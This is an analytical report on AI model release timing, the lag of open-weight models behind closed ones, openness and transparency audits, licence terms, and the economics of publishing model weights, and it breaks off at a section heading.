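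Altman expects "confidence in safety to increasingly set the pace of AI progress," according to SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*. Release dates so far support this only modestly. GPT-6.2 Astra was available by 17 November, when the research group Epoch AI published results for it. That was at most 77 days after GPT-6 Astra, about the same as OpenAI's median gap in 2025. Without the pauses, OpenAI might have moved faster and would probably have released GPT-6.1 between the two. KQED reports that OpenAI expects to have to pause again.

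### Musk's promise of a new model every month

On 28 June 2026, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX planned to release a model trained entirely from scratch every month for the rest of the year, according to 钛媒体's *马斯克：SpaceX计划今年每月发布一个全新的人工智能模型*. The promise is fairly easy to check because it specifies the product, the interval and the end date. It required six models by 31 December. Monthly releases would have been about four and a half times xAI's pace in 2025.

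钛媒体 reported that dozens of leading engineers from the company's rocket and satellite projects were moving much of their time to AI, which gave some reason to take the prospect of monthly releases seriously. But 钛媒体 also questioned whether that pace was realistic, since xAI had missed release dates before.

Grok 4.5 met the first deadline. It was already in private testing at SpaceX and Tesla when Musk made the promise, and PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) reported that public access would begin on 9 July. Grok 4.5 also had a new base model, so "trained from scratch" was a reasonable description.

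The next main version on record is Grok 4.7, which the security company Gray Swan included in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December. SpaceXAI may have released a Grok 4.6 in between, but that would still make only three models when five were due. Unless the company released others under different names, it missed the target by at least two models.

It is also unclear whether Grok 4.7 counts toward the promise. SpaceXAI could have trained a new base model or continued from V9, and the change from 4.3 to 4.5 shows that outsiders can't tell which from the version number. To check, they would need a description of the training run or access to the base weights. Musk called the monthly models a plan, which is weaker than a guarantee, but anyone who scheduled work around them would have been disappointed.

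### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Release dates can also measure how far open-weight models are behind the best closed ones. Raschka takes an open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale, and finds the first publicly available closed model to match or beat it. The lag is the number of days between the two releases.

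On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The 93-day lag includes 29 days that passed after Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, when the lag was 64 days. Ergo's lag grew from 175 to 177 days because its weights had been out for two days. A lag measured "as of today" grows by a day every day until a better open model arrives, and then drops. Kimi K3, for example, was 95 days behind when Moonshot released it in July. If no better open model had appeared before K3.1 Pro, the lag would have reached at least 190 days by 3 November.

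Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives two other estimates. One comes from Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index combines many tests. The average gap on this index is eight points, which Epoch converts to about four months, although the gap on 1 September was five points.

The other is Mozilla's own estimate of 4.4 months, based on data from the organisation METR. METR times skilled people on tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6 this was about 12 hours. Mozilla estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)).

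| Measure | Comparison | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Best open model overall | 93 days (64 at release) |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Best American open model | 177 days (175 at release) |
| Epoch AI, reported by Mozilla, September 2026 | Average gap on a combined index | About 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |

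These figures are compatible. Raschka's 93 days was measured a month after a strong open release, while Epoch's figure averages over good and bad periods. The 177-day figure is longer because it excludes the leading open models, which are Chinese. Anyone quoting a single number should say which model it refers to and whether the count of days ended at release.

Mozilla also estimates that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. I would not put much weight on that projection.

 

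Mozilla calls its fit simplified. Raschka's lags at release do not shrink steadily. They were 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

A lag measured in months also hides large differences between tasks. In Mozilla's comparison, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on a test of work in a computer terminal, against 88.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 led a public ranking for building website interfaces, but on professional knowledge work it was 92 rating points behind Claude Fable 5, the widest such gap among the tests the models shared. Most of these results came from the companies selling the models.

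### What launch dates leave out

All of these lags compare only published models. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The main model involved in the July break-in is one example of an unpublished model. 日本時事新聞 reports that it was an internal research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI did not plan to release. If closed developers hold back more than open ones do, the real gap is longer than the published one.

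A public launch also follows a period of private use. OpenAI's staff work with a model before the public gets it, and SpaceX and Tesla employees had Grok 4.5 at least 11 days before its launch. Some models never become generally available. OpenAI, for example, offers some of its cyber and biology capabilities only to vetted specialists.

An open-weight model can have two release dates, one for the hosted service and one for the download. Mozilla has a separate category for models whose developers have promised weights but not yet released them. Raschka uses the date the weights become public, which suits someone who wants to run the model privately but is too late for someone who only wants to use it through an app. Neither date shows whether the developer published the model card on time, or how thoroughly it tested the weights before releasing them irreversibly.

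## What is inside a release: audits of openness

A launch date doesn't show what a developer published with a model's weights. Some auditors check which files people can download and under what licence. Others check how much a company discloses about a model, even one that nobody outside the company can download. A company can do well on one kind of audit and badly on the other.

### Audits of the released files

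A research group at Radboud University in the Netherlands runs the European Open Source AI Index, which covers generative models that their makers describe as open. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) introduced it in February 2025 as the successor to Opening Up ChatGPT, a comparison table they launched in July 2023.

Under the rules in the European Open Source AI Index's *Main database of generative AI systems*, assessors grade each model as open, partial or closed on a list of criteria and link to their evidence. Training code, for example, counts as open if outsiders can read all the code for processing the data, training the model and tuning it, and as partial if they can read only some of that code.

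The index used 14 criteria in December 2025 and 12 by April 2026. It dropped the two about convenience, which were whether people could install the model as a software package and whether it had an API. The list of 27 August 2026 has 123 entries and appears to run from most to least open. YuLan-Mini, from China's Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence, comes first, Apertus second and OLMo fourth. OpenAI's gpt-oss is 61st, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 82nd, Meta's Llama 4 86th and Grok 2 second to last.

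I don't read much into small differences in rank. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 28th in December to 74th in August. Dropping the two convenience criteria probably explains part of that fall, since DeepSeek sells access through an API, but the assessors may also have changed some of its grades.

Kalra (2025) explains in *Weighting Openness Criteria Across Different AI Domains* that the Model Openness Framework separates completeness (which parts a developer releases) from openness (what the licences on those parts allow). Under the framework, a developer can't make up for missing training data with a good research paper, as it could under a points system. LF AI & Data, a branch of the Linux Foundation, turned the framework into the Model Openness Tool, which lets developers classify their own models.

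Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the "data recipe" that the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition asks for. Mozilla mistakenly printed the ten points of the older Open Source Definition next to this finding. That definition is for ordinary software and doesn't cover training data.

The result looks sound, because the analyst firm RedMonk found much the same in a larger sample. In *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, RedMonk reports that 28 of the 68 models it tracked were closed and that none of the other 40 qualified as open-source AI. Among the developers that came closer, IBM published detailed training documentation without the code, and DeepSeek published code for reinforcement learning but not for the whole training process.

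Both counts were selective, so they don't show that nobody publishes data. Mozilla chose its sixteen for being notable, and RedMonk left out OLMo and Pythia because they weren't competitive enough with the models in its sample. In the Mozilla report's introduction, Mozilla's chief technology officer praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing its model's weights, data and training code.

### An audit of what companies disclose

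*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers closed models as well as open ones. It scored 13 companies out of 100, using 100 indicators, only one of which is about open weights. Thirty-four indicators are about what went into the model, such as data, computing power and code. Another 30 are about the model and its release, including whether the company publishes a change log and a roadmap of future models. The other 36 are about how people use the model and what the company does about misuse.

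The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. In 2025, IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Among companies scored in both 2024 and 2025, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2.

The drop of about 17 points in the average exaggerates how much companies cut back. Wan and colleagues replaced many of the indicators and made several others harder to satisfy. They also scored four companies for the first time, including the two lowest scorers, xAI and Midjourney. Without those two, the 2025 average would have been about 45.5.

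Who wrote the reports also affects the comparison between years. In 2024, every company scored had submitted its own report, often with information it had never published before. For 2025, Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted reports and six for which the researchers had to compile one. Mistral was among the six, so some of its 37-point loss may come from not taking part. Meta and OpenAI submitted reports in both years and still lost 29 and 14 points, which is better evidence of a real decline. There were also some clear reversals, such as AI21 Labs disclosing the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

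Companies that publish weights aren't necessarily transparent about anything else. Wan and colleagues report an average transparency score of 30 for DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which they scored on downloadable models. The paper's group averages imply an average of about 40 for Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, which were scored on closed models.

IBM's results show how the two kinds of audit differ. The company scored 95 for transparency with Granite 3.3, but Granite 4.0 ranks only 71st on the European list. A company can earn most of the transparency points by describing what it did, while the European index also requires it to release the data and code.

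### Three releases, part by part

In August 2025 xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5, an older model that the European index lists as Grok 2, after its repository's name. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. Apertus 1.5, from the universities ETH Zürich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, succeeds a model they released in September 2025.

The table uses the 12 current criteria of the European Open Source AI Index. It gives 1 point for open, ½ for partial and 0 for closed, as in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, a 2024 paper on the index's predecessor. The scores for Grok and Kimi follow the index's written notes in *Grok 2* and *Kimi K2.5*, with 0 for data, papers and datasheets where those notes are blank. The scores for Apertus follow *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), except those for code documentation and datasheets, which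 carry over from the index's favourable notes on Apertus 1.0.

| Part | Grok 2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model data | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Final model data | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Base weights | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Final weights | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training code | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Code documentation | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hardware documentation | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Preprint | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| Peer-reviewed paper | 0 | 0 | 0 |
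| Model card | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Datasheet | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Licence | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total out of 12** | **1½** | **3** | **11** |

The scores for Kimi's preprint and model card are the most debatable, and full marks for both would raise its total to 4. Either way, its lead over Grok comes entirely from documentation. Neither release provides enough to find out what the model was trained on or to repeat the training. Moonshot created a GitHub repository for Kimi K2.5, but the assessors found no code in it.

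Moonshot published more with its next model, Kimi K3. According to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026), the weights came with a detailed technical report and three pieces of training infrastructure, called MoonEP, FlashKDA and AgentEnv. That might earn half a point for training code.

Xu and colleagues list every dataset they used to train Apertus 1.5, with its version and licence, and all of the datasets can be downloaded. They also published the code for preparing the data, training the model and testing it, the weights from each main stage of training, and the charter of principles they used to shape the model's behaviour.

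This openness limited what the team could train on. The team used only openly available data, left out material with restrictive licences and removed pages from older web crawls if the site's owner had since opted out. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models still trail open-weight ones in capability. Data restrictions may be part of the reason, but public institutions also have less money for training than the largest companies.

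Artificial Analysis (2025) gave OLMo 89, the highest score on its Openness Index when the index launched in December 2025, compared with 67 for NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B v2. The OLMo 3 release included the training data, the software and a full account of how Ai2 trained the model to reason.

Totals like these give every part equal weight, which few readers would do. A peer-reviewed paper counts as much as the final weights, although running the model requires the weights and not the paper. Kalra points out that researchers care most about reproducing a model, while musicians and artists care more about where the training material came from and who gets credit. For most purposes, the individual rows are more useful than the total.

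### How licences narrow a release

Both Grok 2.5 and Kimi K2.5 get 0 for their licences, but the terms are quite different. These are three common restrictions:

| Restriction | Example | Who it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Non-commercial use only | Cohere's Command A | Any business that wants to use the model in a product |
| No training of other models | Grok 2.5 | Developers who want to use the model or its output to build a different one |
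| Size thresholds | Llama 4, above 700 million monthly users | Mainly large competitors |

xAI's licence allows people to fine-tune Grok 2.5 but not to use it to create or improve another general-purpose model. This ban matters because developers often train new models on the output of stronger ones. The engineer Tim Kellogg called the licence "custom with some anti-competitive terms", as Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* reported.

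Licence terms can tighten from one version to the next. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, traces Moonshot's "modified MIT" licence back to Kimi K2 in July 2025. Companies had to display the name "Kimi K2" in products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, but they didn't need permission. K3 introduced a separate agreement that Moonshot requires from larger cloud services. The threshold for this agreement is $20 million in annual revenue, a twelfth of the old revenue threshold, and the obligation is much heavier.

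Interconnected, a technology blog, called the K3 threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is already above it. The licence may also affect ordinary users. The K3 weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so most people will have to use the model through a cloud service, and the licence gives Moonshot a say in which large companies can offer one.

About half of the well-known open releases have no such restrictions. RedMonk found standard open-source licences on 20 of the 40 downloadable models it examined. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) puts the figure at five of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report.

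Apertus 1.5 received a full mark for licensing under Apache 2.0, but people have to accept an acceptable-use policy before they can download the weights. Mozilla's review put "partial" and "gated" releases in the same category, so its assessors might not have given Apertus full marks for access.

### The dispute over the term "open source"

Moonshot calls Kimi K3 open source, and Musk uses the same term for Grok. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to this use of the term in August 2026, after Meta released a new open-weight model. Mark Zuckerberg had correctly called it open-weight, but The New York Times described it as "open-source", in quotation marks.

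Marcus's *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight* compares publishing weights to handing over a cake without the recipe. A developer who thinks a model would be safer without Reddit posts in its training data can't remove them and retrain it. Regulators can't check the data for instructions on making biological weapons, and scientists can't check it for the answers to their tests. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests.

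Marcus is right about all of these, but he understates the value of being able to keep and adapt a fixed copy of a model. Many researchers already use open weights. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) found that 44% of scientific papers from the first half of 2026 that used a single family of models used an open-weight one. Dunivin doesn't take this as a turn toward open science, because most of the recent growth came from Chinese models such as Qwen, and cost, performance and availability may explain the choice just as well.

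OpenUK's *The Commons we have not yet created* (2026) raises a different objection, that an open-weight model is a "revocable gift" which a company could withdraw at any time. This overstates the risk for weights that people have already downloaded under a permissive licence. The objection is more convincing for future models, because if Moonshot stopped publishing weights, outsiders could keep using K3 but couldn't train a K4 by the same method. OpenUK also criticises OLMo, which seems unfair because Ai2 publishes the data and code that would let others continue its work.

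The main defence of the looser usage is practical. According to RedMonk, pragmatists argue that training data licences are very complicated, the datasets are enormous, and a definition that no leading model meets isn't much use. Developers also have a legal reason not to disclose their data, since a published list would help copyright holders decide whom to sue.

These are good reasons for withholding data, but they don't justify calling the result open source. The term "open-weight" is just as short, and a developer can use it without publishing anything extra. Apertus shows that a team can publish all its data if it chooses the data with that in mind, though perhaps with some loss of performance. The European index's assessors called DeepSeek "at best 'open weights'" and too closed for serious auditing.

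Governments have proposed more precise labels. On 29 May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026), a group of seven large democracies, approved four non-binding categories:

- **Weights Available AI:** weights and the code to run them, under a licence that restricts use.
- **Open Weights AI:** the same files under an open-source licence.
- **Open Source AI:** also the training code and the training data, except data that the developer cannot share for legal or technical reasons and must describe instead.
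- **Open Source AI with Open Data:** all of these, with the full training data.

Grok 2.5 and Kimi K3 would both be classed as Weights Available AI, two categories below the "open source" their makers claim. Apertus 1.5 fits the last category if its acceptable-use policy doesn't count as a restriction. The Open Source Initiative (2026) helped draft the text and notes that it allows fewer exceptions for withheld data than the organisation's own definition. RedMonk expects "open weights" to become the usual term because no leading model qualifies for either of the open-source categories.

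### What the audits miss

Audits are better at finding missing files than faulty ones. The European assessors noticed that Kimi K2.5's repository was empty, but their rules don't require them to run published code. A developer could publish training code with a missing library or the wrong settings and still get full marks. The Model Openness Tool has the same weakness, since developers fill it in themselves.

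Fully testing a release would mean retraining the model and comparing the results, which hardly anyone can afford. Training Apertus 1.0, for example, took a national supercomputer and 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Outsiders can still run smaller checks, such as testing whether the data-cleaning code produces the published dataset.

The quality of documentation is also hard to grade. The European rules call for "comprehensive" model cards and code documentation, which leaves a lot to the assessor's judgment. Wan and colleagues found that companies often published test results without enough detail for others to reproduce them. Such a company can still earn a point for disclosing its results, although it loses the separate point for reproducibility.

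Most grades also go out of date quickly. The European Open Source AI Index normally grades the largest model in the latest version of a family, and acknowledges that this doesn't show how models have changed over time. Its August 2026 list still had Kimi K2.5, a month after Moonshot published the weights of K3 under more restrictive terms. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* is stricter about updates. A new version gets credit only for what its developer discloses about that version, so a developer can't rely on an old paper without stating which parts still apply.

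The transparency index has this problem too because it scores one model per company per year. Its December 2025 edition assessed OpenAI on o3, although the company had launched three newer main models by the end of that year. It assessed xAI on Grok 3, so the company's score of 14 doesn't apply to the Grok 2.5 weights.

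## Commercial reasons to publish or withhold: theory and market data

Meta used about $170 million worth of computing power to train Llama 3.1 405B, according to an estimate in Taboga's *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). It then let people download the weights for free. A company that gives away weights usually expects to earn the money back some other way. Its chances of doing so depend on what else it sells, how far ahead its model is, and whether it has enough chips to serve customers itself.

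### What a company can gain by publishing

Free weights attract developers, who adapt a model to their own products and often publish the result. The November 2026 version of Xu, Wang and colleagues' *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) cites a count of more than 150,000 published adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models. These adaptations help Alibaba only if it learns from them or sells something else to the developers who make them.

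Some evidence suggests that a release stimulates useful work. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, compared about 6,400 language-model researchers with about 4,800 programmers working on non-AI projects. After Meta released the first LLaMA model in February 2023, the researchers' activity on GitHub rose by 40% to 140% relative to the programmers', depending on the method and the period. However, Habibi had no data on who used LLaMA, and the researchers' activity was already rising moderately before the release.

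Publishing can also weaken a rival's paid product. Lambert describes this as companies wanting to "commoditize their complements", the things people buy along with a company's main product. If models become cheap, people have more to spend on the chips, cloud services and applications that go with them. Gillin (2026) reports in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* that Nvidia, which sells chips, publishes the Nemotron models and paid nearly $13 billion for Hugging Face in September 2026. A company that sells only models has no such reason to make them cheap. A developer interviewed for *From OSS to Open Source AI* (2026) said startups rarely open their models because "the model itself is all they have".

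*Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg's 2024 remark that open-source software "often becomes an industry standard". He argued that if other companies build on Meta's technology, Meta can more easily use their innovations in its own products. A standard is most valuable when it is hard to leave. Taboga lists several difficulties in changing models, such as reconfiguring tools and permissions, but also reports that the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

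A good public model may help a company recruit, since researchers can see the quality of its work. This argument is plausible but poorly tested. Habibi cites earlier research on software companies that published code to show their technical skill, but Habibi did not measure hiring.

Finally, publishing weights lets a company reach users it lacks the chips to serve, because other companies can run the model on their own chips. Taboga reports that Moonshot paused new subscriptions within days of launching Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand exceeded its capacity. Moonshot may also earn money when others host the model, because its licence requires larger hosting services to have a separate agreement.

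### What a company can protect by withholding

The most obvious cost of publishing is lost subscription and API revenue. The developer of a closed model sets its price, but once the weights are released under a permissive licence, any cloud company can offer the same model, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of renting the chips. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, against $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. DeepSeek chose that price itself, but it could not have charged close to $60 for long with the weights available.

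Rivals can also copy a model, and keeping the weights private only partly prevents this. Distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers, requires only API access. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. Taboga notes that the accusations are contested and that Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data for K3.

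Distillation works less well for long tasks. A copy learns from situations the original model got into, so it has little guidance after a mistake of its own. If the copy departs from the original's path with probability ε at each step, it departs at least once in T steps with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^T, which is 63% for a 1% chance per step over 100 steps. Developers also hide much of their models' reasoning. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* adds that the most valuable material for training coding agents is now the simulated environments they practise in, and developers can hide these more easily than answers.

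Published weights remove some of these obstacles. A rival can run the model as often as it likes without an account that the developer could ban, or it can continue training from the weights.

The cost of support is a weaker reason to withhold. A developer has to document a public model and manage the risks of releasing it, but it doesn't have to pay to run the model for everyone who downloads it. Jamison and Yu point out in *Competing for the Future of AI* (2026) that users who run a model themselves take on the integration, debugging and upkeep. A company can limit its support costs further by refusing outside contributions, as SpaceXAI does with Grok Build.

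### What the economic models predict

Habibi's model is about a company that owns some of the applications that could use its language model and competes with a free alternative. In each period the company can open its model permanently or keep it closed for another period. If it opens the model, everyone's use helps to improve it:

next quality = current quality + ψ × the company's computing + φ × outsiders' computing

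Here ψ and φ measure how efficiently each group's work improves the model. If the company keeps the model closed, it earns API fees but loses the outsiders' contribution. Developers who find the API too expensive use the free alternative and improve that instead. A company with a closed model therefore has a reason to charge less than the price that would bring in the most money today.

The company opens its model only if its lead over the free alternative is below a certain threshold. Companies that own a moderate share of the applications have the strongest reason to publish. A company with few applications gains little from a better model and prefers to collect API fees, while one that owns nearly all the applications hardly needs outsiders' help.

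Habibi compared these predictions with 86 real models, using their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. For every 10 points by which a model beat the best open one, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to open it. Models from Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 20 percentage points more likely to be open than models with a similar lead from other for-profit developers. This fits the theory, but the group has only three companies, so Meta's policy alone could account for much of the difference.

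Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion by a different route. In their model, a developer with openness ω (from 0 to 1) receives this share of the revenue from the final product:

εω + δ(1 − ω)

The first term is the reputational gain from openness, and the second is the developer's negotiated share of sales. A developer prefers to keep a strong model closed because it can earn a lot without anyone adapting it. Partial openness is more attractive when the model is weak and needs outside improvement. This resembles Google's practice of publishing smaller models while keeping its best ones closed. The researchers chose the values of ε, so a company can't use their analysis to estimate how much a good reputation is worth.

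Xu, Wang and colleagues study a developer that also sells access to its model. Its customer, a company building an application, gets better at using the model through experience. Openness makes the model easier to adapt now, but some of the published knowledge will also help the customer switch to a rival later. The customer stays if

k × early use ≥ openness

where k is how much the customer learns that is specific to this model. Putting the numbers from one of the paper's illustrations into its formulas gives these results:

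| Learning (k) | Most profitable strategy | Fee | Openness, out of 1.5 | Does the customer stay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | "Harvest": earn what it can now | 2.5 | 1.5 | No |
| 0.20 | "Defend": restrict what rivals can reuse | 2.5 | 0.33 | Yes |
| 0.25 | "Dominate": encourage use with a low fee | 0.5 | 1.29 | Yes |

Openness falls sharply and then recovers. A very open developer may therefore be confident of keeping its customers, or may have given up on keeping them. Outsiders would have to look at its prices to tell which.

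In the same model, a legal requirement to be fully open could backfire. With k at 0.25, the developer could no longer keep the customer, so it would raise its fee from 0.5 to 2.5. By the paper's formulas, the customer's early investment in the application would fall from 5.1 to 3.1, but its later investment would rise from 12.9 to 14.1. Xu, Wang and colleagues call this outcome an "openness trap" if the early loss to society exceeds the later gain.

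Jamison and Yu estimate what openness is worth, using 95 open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI. They find that the short-term benefits cover less than half of the immediate costs. They argue that the rest is covered by the value of a larger community, which helps the company build a better next model. In their data, having 100 more outside developers was associated with an increase of about 0.05 in the next model's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1.

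The data don't include the companies' actual costs. Jamison and Yu set the costs so that their model would match the companies' choices, then attribute to future benefits whatever short-term benefits don't explain. By this method, a company that published a model by mistake, or out of principle, would appear to expect large future profits. The estimate for next-model quality is also based on only 62 pairs of models.

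Jamison and Yu found that openness made weaker models more attractive to developers, but the effect shrank as quality rose and became negative above about 0.43 on the quality scale. They suggest that openness matters less for the best models because these are too large for most people to run themselves. The median model scored only 0.17, so relatively few models in the study were above 0.43.

### Why a delayed opening keeps slipping

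Some companies plan to publish a model after it has earned most of its money. An example with invented numbers shows why the planned release date can be hard to keep.

Suppose a model earns 100 in month 0 and 40% less each month after that. Opening its weights halves all remaining revenue but brings a fixed benefit of 40, for example from new developers. In month *t* the remaining revenue is 250 × 0.6^t, so opening the weights then costs half of that, or 125 × 0.6^t. The last three columns give the net gain from opening in each month, depending on what happens to the benefit while the company waits.

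| Month of opening | Revenue lost | Benefit stays at 40 | Benefit shrinks 10% a month | Benefit shrinks 40% a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | −85 | −85 | −85 |
| 2 | 45 | −5 | −12.6 | −30.6 |
| 3 | 27 | 13 | 2.2 | −18.4 |
| 4 | 16.2 | 23.8 | 10.0 | −11.0 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 30.3 | 13.9 | −6.6 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 36.5 | 15.6 | −2.4 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 37.9 | 15.1 | −1.4 |

If the benefit of publishing the model is fixed at 40, publishing becomes better than staying closed in month 3, when it would lose the company 27. But waiting until month 4 reduces the loss to 16.2, and each further month of waiting is better still. The company can therefore sincerely intend to publish the model and still have a reason to delay each time it reviews the decision.

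If the benefit of publishing shrinks as fast as the revenue, publishing is never profitable, because the company always loses about three times as much as it gains. If the benefit shrinks by 10% a month, the best time to publish is month 7. A company will therefore choose a date only if it loses something by waiting and the benefit of publishing shrinks more slowly than the revenue.

In Habibi's model, competition limits how long a company can wait to publish. Nobody switches to a newly opened model that is worse than the free alternative, so a company that waits too long has nothing useful to publish. In the example, if a better open model were due in month 6, the company should publish in month 5. In practice, it would have to guess when its rivals will release their models.

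The 40% monthly decline is probably too fast for most models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that the pressure on closed developers from outside competition rose from 0.53 to 1.09 log points a year as open-weight models caught up. If revenue fell at the higher rate, about 9% a month, opening the model in the example would not beat staying closed until about month 30.

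A public promise with a clear deadline can give a developer more reason to publish by making delay embarrassing. Keeping a promise to open a model once its successor is out costs relatively little revenue, since many paying customers will have moved to the successor by then.

### What usage and share prices show

In 2025 cheap open models took less business from closed ones than their prices might suggest. MIT Sloan, summarising research by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, reports that closed models processed nearly 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many models. Open models achieved about 90% of the closed models' performance at release and cost 87% less to run. *State of AI* (2026), another analysis of OpenRouter, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. That figure compares different models, and expensive ones are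 often better, so it probably understates how customers would respond if a model's price were cut.

The balance changed quickly in 2026. Taboga estimates weekly use on OpenRouter as follows, counting only the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in the third column:

| Week beginning | All models, trillion tokens | Four US developers' closed models | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
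| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

Gillin reports a similar change at Vercel, another service that connects developers to models. Open-weight models' share of its traffic rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026.

These figures measure share of tokens, not revenue. Use of closed developers' models on OpenRouter nearly tripled in the first half of 2026. In mid-2025, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open ones. If those prices had still applied in July 2026 and all the other traffic had gone to open models, the four companies' 23% of tokens would have accounted for about 70% of spending. OpenRouter's data also exclude ChatGPT subscriptions and other direct sales. Still, a closed developer that had expected to keep its share of a fast-growing market would have been badly wrong.

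Share price changes after a model release suggest which companies investors thought were most exposed to it. After DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17.0% because investors thought cheaper training would reduce demand for chips. Nvidia's quarterly revenue instead rose from $44 billion to $82 billion between April 2025 and April 2026. After Kimi K3 in July 2026, Nvidia fell only 4.6%, while Moonshot's Chinese rivals Zhipu and MiniMax fell 35.1% and 17.1%. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have large cloud and consumer businesses, fell 0.7% and 1.3%.

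This fits the argument about complements. Zhipu and MiniMax also publish weights, but that didn't protect them from a better open model. However, Taboga did not try to isolate the effect of either release, and both periods included company earnings reports. The July period also coincided with renewed conflict between the United States and Iran and a wider fall in chip stocks.

### What bond markets show

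Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, looked for a broader effect on US government bonds. Long-term interest rates partly reflect what investors expect from the economy. People who expect to be much richer, or who fear a catastrophe, have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates. An earlier study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that rates fell around the release of leading AI models, almost all of them closed.

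Björkegren added more open-weight models, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed releases between late 2022 and 2025. The study measured changes in bond yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after, relative to the general trend. The results for 30-year bonds were as follows, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point):

| Releases | Change in yield | Strength of evidence |
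|---|---|---|
| Closed | Down 13 to 18 | p of 0.01 or below |
| Open | Up 11 to 15 | p between 0.04 and 0.08 |
| Difference between them | 27 to 30 | p below 0.01 |

When Björkegren combined all 47 releases, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The difference between open and closed releases persisted when the study dropped individual releases, used shorter or longer periods, or compared the results with those for randomly chosen dates, though some of these tests gave weaker results. The study found no similar difference when it split the models by performance or by distance from the best model, or when it split the open models by country.

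The explanation is much less certain than the pattern. Open models might lead more companies to borrow for their own AI projects, which would push rates up. Investors might also expect open models to bring faster growth or greater danger. Or the two kinds of release may have happened to coincide with different economic news.

That last possibility is hard to rule out because the periods overlap heavily. Forty-seven periods of 31 trading days add up to 1,457 days, about twice the number of trading days in the years covered. Björkegren's method adjusts for the overlap by assuming that the effects of overlapping releases add together.

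Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show whether a company would profit from publishing. The study's results for technology companies' shares are more relevant, but too noisy to support a conclusion. The study mainly shows that investors may respond differently to news about open and closed models.

### Reasons companies have given

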